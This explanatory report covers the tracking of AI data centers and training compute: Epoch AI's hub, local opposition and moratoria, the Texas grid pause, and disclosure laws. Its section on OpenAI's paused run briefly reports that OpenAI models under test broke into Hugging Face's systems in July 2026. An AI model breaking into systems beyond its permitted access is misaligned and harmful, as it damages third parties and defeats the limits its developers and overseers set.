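Every forecast was at least two months too early. The researchers have since revised their models, so some of the difference may come from lower estimates of capacity rather than slow building. Their forecast of the biggest site's size was more accurate. They expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it had an estimated 1.475 million by the end of November. An error of a few months matters little for studying the next three years, but it could matter a lot to a regulator trying to act before a site opens.

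### What the hub leaves out

The hub covered an estimated 45% of the AI compute deployed worldwide as of November 6, 2026, up from about 15% at launch. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 78%, so the hub could be missing anywhere from 22% to 70% of the world's AI compute. If the tracked sites held 10 million H100-equivalents, the world total would be about 22 million at the central estimate, with a range of 13 million to 33 million.

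The launch figure is also uncertain. It is based on an estimate that about 15 million H100-equivalents had reached customers by late 2025, but Epoch AI's Stargate report later put sales by the end of that year at about 20 million. The original 13 sites would have held closer to 12% of that larger total.

Much of the missing compute is probably in smaller data centers. Epoch AI usually includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, though it accepts smaller sites outside the United States. It also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Most of the listed sites are American, partly because many US local governments put permits online. Without permits, researchers can still watch a building go up, but they know much less about what will be built after it.

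The Production Gap Report also scales up from a sample, but its sample covers most of the world's production. Scaling up from 45% would leave more than half of a global compute figure to assumption. The rows also need checking before anyone adds up the sites, because the data behind a June 2026 Epoch AI chart includes an entry labeled as a test that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site.

### Owners and users

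The company that owns the chips often rents them to someone else. In the records described in Epoch AI's guide to the database, 86 of 96 sites have a named chip owner and 71 have a named user. Each name is labeled "confident", "likely" or "speculative". For example, Microsoft's ownership of Fairwater Wisconsin is clear, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as likely users.

A data center's users can also change faster than its buildings. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 1 in Memphis. In May 2026 its competitor Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A list of owners would still attribute the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of that site, but not how the compute is split between them.

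The hub can show roughly how much compute exists at a site, but for this reason it often can't show how much of that a particular company controls, let alone how much goes to training.

### What counts as planned

The hub includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the researchers think it has a significant chance of being completed. Large sites take a few years to build, so the hub's data usually extend two to three years ahead. In late 2026, that means to 2028 or 2029, so the hub can't yet support a comparison like the one in the 2019 Production Gap Report, which extended 11 years ahead.

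This rule is much stricter than the one for Global Energy Monitor's coal plant tracker, which also lists plants that developers have only announced. But it applies to a site as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that work has begun on every building. Once a first phase is under way, the projected capacity can include later phases that are still mostly plans.

At New Carlisle, for example, the planned capacity of 1,925 MW includes 888 MW for buildings 19 to 32, a figure that depends on an air quality permit filed in May 2026. The researchers estimated an opening date of March 2028 by adding 22 months to May 2026, because earlier buildings had taken that long to open after reaching a similar stage. However, on its page for the site, Epoch AI reports both that foundations were visible in May and that the same land was still bare on June 3. If the June description is correct, the estimated date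 is probably too early.

The five largest planned sites, ranked by IT power at completion, were these in November 2026:

| Site | Operating IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion | Planned H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | 2028 | 4.5 million |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 0 (April) | 1,750 | 2028 | 4.6 million (April estimate) |
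| Meta Hyperion | 0 | 1,632 | 2028 | 3.7 million (June estimate) |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,531 | 2027 | 1.8 million (August estimate) |

Together they would have 9.1 GW, of which about 2.7 GW is operating. New Carlisle would have more power than the New Mexico site but well under half the compute, because the researchers expect it to use Amazon's own chips.

Planned compute is even less certain than current compute, because nobody knows which chips a company will install in 2028. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Its log lists no change in the site's planned power. Epoch AI now expected fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there and 202,000 more of the older B300s. The revision removed more planned compute than the entire Abilene site contains. Anyone tracking planned compute over time would need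 to separate such revisions from real changes in companies' plans, much as readers of the Production Gap Report have to separate the effects of new benchmarks from those of new mines.

Projected power changes too. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW of total facility power by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power by mid-2028. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 2.7 to 3.2 GW of total facility power, a reduction of 4% to 18%. Comparing the two published figures without this conversion would overstate the reduction as almost a third.

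### Why announcements overstate what gets built

Lists broader than Epoch AI's show projects earlier. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, launched a tracker with more than 500 planned data centers in the United States. Power plants that want to connect to the grid appear in public queues, but data centers have no such list. Three people spent most of a summer assembling one, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. They read hundreds of state environmental permits, including 312 pages on OpenAI's Texas project, which appeared under the name Longhorn Data Center. They also used investor presentations and local news reports of county meetings. One project in a permit file could lead them to another 20 on the developer's website.

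A list of proposed data centers is useful to residents who want to object before construction begins. Its total is a poor forecast, though, because developers haven't committed to building many of the projects. Cleanview notes that some developers advertise a 1 GW data center in the hope of attracting a tenant. If no tenant signs up, the developer has little reason to build it. Some developers also approach several utilities about a single project. A company that wants one 500 MW site and applies for power in three places can add 1,500 MW to a count of proposals. Holding companies make these duplicates hard to spot. Meta, for instance, has used the name Wildcat LLC.

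Companies also tend to announce a site's final size without saying when each phase will open. OpenAI said that its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Milam County to reach 1.2 GW only at the end of 2028. At Lordstown, it found some cleared land but no visible construction of a large data center, and no basis for estimating a completion date. The Federation of American Scientists also found mismatches between announcements and satellite images in case studies of a data center in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis.

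Some of the apparent exaggeration comes from mixing megawatt figures that measure different things. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility. At Colossus 2, the SpaceX filing describes the first group of chips as using 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives about 1,300 MW for the same site, but that is the capacity to generate electricity, including batteries. All of these figures can be correct, but adding them would give a meaningless total.

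A project can change users even after it has started. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A count based on OpenAI's announcements would have recorded a cancellation, and a count that added Microsoft's announcement without removing OpenAI's would have included the same 900 MW twice. The hub lists the expansion as a separate site with Microsoft as its user, so it counts the planned buildings exactly once.

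## Local campaigns that use data center records

People who live near a proposed data center can read many of the same permits and planning files that Epoch AI and Cleanview use. They need to learn about the project while someone can still refuse it, and to know who can, but they don't need to know how many H100-equivalents the building would hold.

### How residents found out

In Brighton, Colorado, a city of about 40,000 people near Denver, a retired television journalist named Stacey Baca noticed that the city was looking for expertise on data center noise. She filed an open records request and learned that a planning firm had met city officials in January and July 2025. Notes from the first meeting listed water demand and cooling technology as concerns. The proposal, called the Silo, was for eight buildings with 2.5 million square feet of floor space. Another neighbor first spotted the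 site in the background of a TikTok video.

Residents later spoke for hours at a city council meeting. The council moved ahead with a one-year moratorium on data centers, twice as long as first proposed, and members said the turnout had influenced them. City leaders also announced that the applicant had withdrawn the Silo proposal, according to *Another One Bites The Dust* in The Brockovich Report, a campaigner's newsletter. The companies gave no reason for withdrawing, so the residents' influence is clearer in the moratorium than in the withdrawal. The companies can apply again.

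In New Brunswick, New Jersey, residents stopped a data center project less than two weeks after it became public. The city's redevelopment plan, which the council could change, allowed data centers at 100 Jersey Avenue. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the plan and restore a park originally intended for the site (Jefferson Public Radio, *Inside the Box*, 2026). At 27,000 square feet, the building would have been about a hundredth the size of the Silo.

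Amazon had a stronger legal position in Ashburn, Virginia. It paid $427 million in 2026 for a former university campus, about four times the assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centers. In late July it filed a site plan for four data centers. Many residents objected, and Loudoun County officials disagreed with Amazon about what the zoning permitted. In October, Amazon promised never to build data centers there. It will use most of the land for housing and other development, donate 25 acres to the county and pay $5 million into a housing fund, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. Data centers supply about 39% of the county's budget, so the county had a strong financial reason to let Amazon build.

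Local opposition sometimes fails to stop a data center, even after a vote against it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reports. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator told them they had no authority to impose it and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have also started suing over local refusals.

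Residents in New Brunswick, Brighton or Ashburn would not have gotten early warning from Epoch AI's database, because it adds a site only after construction starts. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the data center industry, finds that cancellations caused by protests typically come earlier, during land purchases, zoning and planning. A list of proposals like Cleanview's can include projects at those stages.

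### Shell companies and confidentiality agreements

Developers often buy land through a company whose name doesn't reveal the owner, as Cleanview found with Meta's Wildcat LLC. They have commercial reasons for this, because a landowner who knew Meta was the buyer might ask for a higher price, and competitors could learn where Meta planned to expand.

A developer may also ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before it tells them how much power and water a project needs. The officials can then negotiate over roads, utilities and tax breaks without telling residents who would benefit. Residents may not learn the details until shortly before the vote. An NDA usually can't override a state's public records law, but many of these laws exempt trade secrets. A records request also helps only people who already suspect a project exists.

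Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some states have now restricted these agreements, but doesn't name the states. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026) reports that Texas lawmakers have proposed making all agreements between data centers and municipalities public. That would reveal the terms of a deal, but residents would also need to see them before the council signs.

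### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that describes its research as objective and nonpartisan. It publishes the totals for free but sells the full reports, which include the data on individual projects, so readers have to pay to check the totals project by project. Its newsletter covers the political risks facing data center projects, and a larger total makes those risks look more serious, though this doesn't mean the totals are wrong.

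Data Center Watch counts blocked and delayed projects together, though delayed projects may still open. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so delayed projects made up almost three quarters of the total.

Other companies count only cancellations. Heatmap Pro, a data service linked to the publication Heatmap News, counts projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's figures for 2025, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports its later figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by another firm, Relae.

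| Publisher | Period | What it counts | Projects | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | at least 25 | not given |
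| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Canceled | not given | at least $260 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

About half of Heatmap Pro's $260 billion comes from July to September. This makes its total for that quarter twice Relae's, although both claim to count cancellations caused by local opposition. They may have included different projects or valued the same ones differently. Heatmap thinks its figure is still too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

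It can also be hard to tell why a project ended. Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by formally denying them and four through zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five, and they could have had financial reasons as well.

News reports often blur these definitions. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) counts all 45 as blocked in its headline but as blocked or delayed in its text. Adding up quarterly totals can also count a project twice, for example if it was delayed in March and blocked in May.

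It's also misleading to compare the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026, because spending on the canceled projects would have stretched over several years. Power is a better basis for comparison. The projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, about 4% of the 106 GW that analysts at BloombergNEF expect US data centers to need by 2035.

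### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas's Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to stop approving grid connections for data centers until they had audited the projects. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, and data centers made up about 90% of the 474 GW they had requested. The grid's record peak demand was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

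Few people expected Texas to need all that power. The commission's chairman had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). A 2025 state law already required developers to prove that they controlled a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. ERCOT had also asked most large projects to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter its first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 500 MW data center, that is $25 million. ERCOT postponed the study because of the audit.

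The pause covered every data center in ERCOT's queue, of any size, whether for AI, cloud storage or cryptocurrency. Developers could still avoid it by building in one of the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or by generating their own power on site, which doesn't require a grid connection, as the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) points out.

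On September 21, Abbott partly closed the second route by asking the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data center projects as well. Kern cites a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen, which found that the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas projects that would power data centers days later. Abbott's press secretary said that no permits had been approved. In October, the same groups noticed in public permit records that some construction permits were still going through. The agency responded by suspending those permits and shutting down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

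Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. On November 16, while Abbott was still in office, the environmental agency resumed normal reviews. ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts but had not published its findings. The first data center permit after reviews resumed appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

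The audit could have become an official register of planned data centers. Abbott wanted information on each project's owners, financing, tax incentives, and power and water use, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT sent developers more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects in the audit had responded by early December. Abbott had said regulators must deny any project that failed to comply.

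ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, so it asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish them. By December 3, developers had indicated they were open to this for only six projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to give each project's county instead of its coordinates. It plans to release the answers in January, and regulators will not name the projects that do not take part.

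The contrast between 95% and six projects suggests that developers disclose much more when a grid connection depends on it. The comparison is imperfect because the mandatory answers were also confidential. Still, a voluntary public register of planned data centers would probably start nearly empty. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the commission a week later.

### Moratoria in other places

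More than 300 US cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoria on data centers, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Some acted before receiving a specific proposal. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026), but it never took effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes Maine as one House vote short of becoming the first state with such a ban.

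New York was the first state to pause permits for large data centers. In June, its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits (Dalban, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order that paused state permits for data centers drawing 50 MW or more. By December, lawmakers were sending her a stricter bill (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

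The 50 MW threshold does more to limit strain on the grid than to limit AI. A data center just under the threshold, with the same chips as Abilene and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, could hold roughly 44,000 to 52,000 H100-equivalents.

In July, colleagues told the sponsors of a statewide data center moratorium in New Mexico that it was "dead on arrival". By December, the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, and lawmakers were discussing an 18-month moratorium. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, had made data centers a major election issue, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One sponsor worried that late converts to a moratorium would weaken the rules that follow it. Virginia lawmakers have also proposed moratoria, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's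 *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on data center construction. The planning website that published McLaren's article reported in November that some leading House Democrats were urging one. Congress had not enacted a pause by early December. A bill to make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades had much broader support, and a House committee approved it 52 to 0 in July.

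### What opponents object to

Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents were mostly concerned about utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. The disputes in Brighton and New Brunswick fit this pattern, and so does the Texas audit, which included questions about power, water, noise and traffic.

Polls also suggest that cost and location matter a lot. In August 2026, Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home. Opinion had been about evenly split a year earlier. In a Politico poll cited by the Uptime Institute, support for a new local data center fell by half if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. According to a blog post by the vendor Enki AI, a Pew survey in March found that more Americans thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, the environment and quality of life than thought they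 were good for them. None of these results shows how many people also fear AI itself.

Some opponents have wider concerns. Bernard (2026), who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, argues in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that local complaints have merged with a broader backlash against AI. Outside the New Brunswick meeting, the activist Ben Dziobek told the crowd, "It's time to build communities, not data centers!"

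Opponents may also leave some of these concerns unstated at public hearings. Local boards usually decide questions of land use, so an opponent who fears AI has a good reason to talk about water instead. But the way disputes end suggests that local concerns are the main ones. The Ashburn deal gave residents housing and an arts center and left Amazon free to build elsewhere, which would not have satisfied someone who wanted less AI.

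### What happens to blocked projects

A canceled project reduces total compute only if the developer doesn't build the same capacity somewhere else. If a developer has applied in several towns for a single data center, one refusal counts as a cancellation, but the developer can still build everything it intended. The published totals don't show what developers do after a cancellation.

Some developers clearly look elsewhere. Tracey Hyatt Bosman, a consultant who helps companies choose sites, told the Wall Street Journal that local restrictions "do limit where we are looking". In Texas, lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider alternatives to ERCOT's connection process. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* (2026) warns that on-site gas generators could bring more construction near rural communities, so pausing grid connections can move pollution as well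 as data centers.

Other projects are only delayed. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline had just nine canceled projects in its database and found that most troubled projects faced delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecasts, agrees that delays and cancellations happen but disputes claims that they affect most of the industry.

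Opposition could still reduce the total if refusals spread faster than developers can find new sites. Heatmap Pro found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. Even a developer that moves to another site loses time and the money it spent on the first application.

There is less evidence that projects shrink. *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (The News International, 2026) reports a count of more than 70 European projects between January and April 2026, but the count combines projects that opponents blocked with those they curtailed. Thresholds like New York's give developers a reason to build smaller data centers or split a large one between sites. Finding out how often they do this, or move instead, would require matching each canceled project with the developer's later applications, which is difficult because a developer may apply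 under a different name through a shell company.

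## What is disclosed about training runs

The public learns about training runs mostly from what companies choose to say and what the law makes them report. A company that already has the chips can start a run without a permit, and nothing visible changes outside the building. Construction of a data center is easier to detect because the developer has to clear land and usually apply for permits, even if it uses a shell company to hide its identity.

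### Why runs are harder to see than buildings

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, but the site's completion date has since slipped to 2028. Overhead images can't distinguish one enormous run from hundreds of experiments, and deals over who uses the chips are often secret, as Epoch AI notes.

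A single run can also use several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model in more than one data center. Someone counting the runs at each data center could count that run twice or miss most of its chips.

It's also hard to tell when a run ends. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually continue training it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' requests.

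Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that compute for this later training has grown much faster than compute for the initial stage. Suppose a developer uses nine units of compute for the initial stage and one for RL. Tripling the RL raises the total from 10 units to 12. If RL also takes nine units, tripling it raises the total from 18 to 36, and a list that recorded only the initial stage would miss three quarters of the compute. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, so a newer model doesn't always come from a bigger run.

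### Estimating the size of a run

Outsiders who know how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate the compute:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that actually goes into training. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published both the inputs and the answer. It used up to 16,000 H100s for a total of 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 80 days (6.9 million seconds) if all of them ran throughout. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilization, the estimate is:

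16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 6.9 million × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, that comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. The estimate from chips was about 17% too high because utilization over the whole period was closer to 34%.

OpenAI has published much less about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. The main text of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains dozens of benchmark scores but no chip count, training time or FLOP count. OpenAI did disclose that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, Nvidia's type of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It's not clear whether "largest" refers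 to chips or to FLOP.

Even the chip count is easy to misreport. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both gave a figure of about 100,000. Brockman said GPUs, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* at one point describes Huang's figure as server racks. At 72 chips per rack, the run would have needed 7.2 million chips and about 15 GW of IT power, nearly as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database combined.

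Records of the site also support the smaller number. On March 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model at Abilene. The unofficial tracking page *GPT-6*, which quotes him, assumes he meant the model that became Astra. In April, only two buildings were operating at Abilene, with about 100,800 chips in total. If Altman meant Astra, its run may have used nearly every chip then operating there.

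OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run or the chips' utilization. If 100,000 of Abilene's chips ran for one to five months at 20% to 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they performed between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, and the assumptions behind it could be wrong. The estimate is good enough to show that Astra's run was probably several times bigger than Llama 3.1's, but not to compare it with another company's run of similar size.

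### What governments require companies to report

A disclosure rule would be most useful for listing planned runs if it applied before the run, required the company to state the compute, and made that figure public. None of the main rules does all three.

| Rule | Before the run? | States the compute? | Public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Yes, if the company knows it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | In force |
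| EU AI Act, list of models | No | Not required | Yes | Required, but unclear whether published |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | For computing clusters; runs had to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | No | Not required | Yes, at release | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not required | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU data center energy reporting | No | No, only power and energy | Mostly as national totals | In force |

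The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then meet extra safety requirements. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching this threshold at tens of millions of euros. At the utilization assumed above, 100,000 of Abilene's chips would reach it in 14 to 28 hours.

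Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that decides in January to start a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March would therefore have to report it in January. Companies allocate compute for large runs in advance, according to the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it.

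The duty leaves gaps in what even officials are told. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The Commission says developers must notify it while they are still developing a model, but a company that plans to keep a model for its own researchers might argue that it need not report it.

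The notices aren't public, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had published one by December 2026. Even a complete list would show models rather than planned training runs, and the article doesn't require it to state their compute. A listed model may not have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

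Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under the Act's Annex XI, this documentation includes training compute, training time and energy use. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, but this requirement covers data rather than compute.

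These summaries give some idea of how companies might treat a public duty to disclose compute. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that many summaries were hard to find and gave most of those it assessed a C for transparency. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. The grades are the lab's own, and Sol may not have needed a separate summary if it was built on Luna. Even so, requiring companies to publish doesn't guarantee that outsiders get a usable number. A compute requirement might be easier to enforce, because it is easy to check whether a company has given a figure.

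The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. More than 30 companies had to explain missing summaries of training content. Other companies, which the Commission has not named, received questions about safety and security. The Mondaq article doesn't mention any questions about the size of planned runs.

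The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that covered plans more directly. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Joe Biden in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. About 50,000 H100s would reach that level, and Abilene now has almost 20 times that capacity.

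In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies file quarterly reports on their plans for the next six months. The public would not have seen the reports, but they would have given officials something like a forecast of training runs. The department never finalized the proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025.

The federal government now relies on a voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed to on December 3, 2026, for hiring auditors, setting up internal controls and arranging board reviews. None of these deadlines is for reporting planned training runs.

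California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including any later reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases such a model, but the report doesn't have to state how much compute the training used. A reader can infer only that the model passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that may be wrong if the company publishes similar reports for smaller models.

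New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by then. They will also have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Officials will learn from registration which companies are large developers, but not what they plan to train. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and adds independent safety audits. An auditor could check a company's compute records, but these laws don't require the company to publish them.

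The EU's energy rules apply to data centers rather than models. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report their energy use, water use and other details each year. That much power would run only about 240 of Abilene's chips, so the rules cover almost any European site that could host a large run. However, the reports cover the previous year, and the EU's database shows the public national totals rather than figures for each site. The underlying directive also calls for operators to publish their own figures, except for trade secrets. Even full publication wouldn't show how much of a site's electricity went into training.

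### OpenAI's largest planned run

Companies sometimes disclose plans when no law requires it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

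Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI added that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on August 28.

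The public learned that a specific company had planned an unusually large run and was holding it back for safety reasons. The public later learned that OpenAI had been holding back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. People would not have learned this much through any of the laws described above while the run was still on hold.

The August announcement still left out almost everything needed to measure the run, including its FLOP, chip count, site and expected duration. OpenAI called it the "largest" of its planned RL runs, but the sizes of the others are also unknown. OpenAI didn't say whether it had made the run smaller before restarting it.

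It is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests that it had not, but in September the company said it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". The number of delayed runs is also uncertain. OpenAI's August post mentions one, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as referring to its largest planned "runs". In its September post, OpenAI said it had held back "certain larger" RL runs, but reported restarting only one large run. Someone keeping a public list wouldn't know whether to enter one run or several.

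OpenAI also announced the restart too late for anyone to object. If the run used 100,000 of Abilene's chips at 20% to 40% utilization, it would have performed between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the four days before the announcement. Even the lower figure is more than three times the EU's threshold.

Outsiders had no good way to check the pause. OpenAI continued its smaller training runs, other research and product work, and it could have used the idle chips for those. The electricity use of its data centers might hardly have changed. So a paused run doesn't necessarily mean that a company is using less compute overall.

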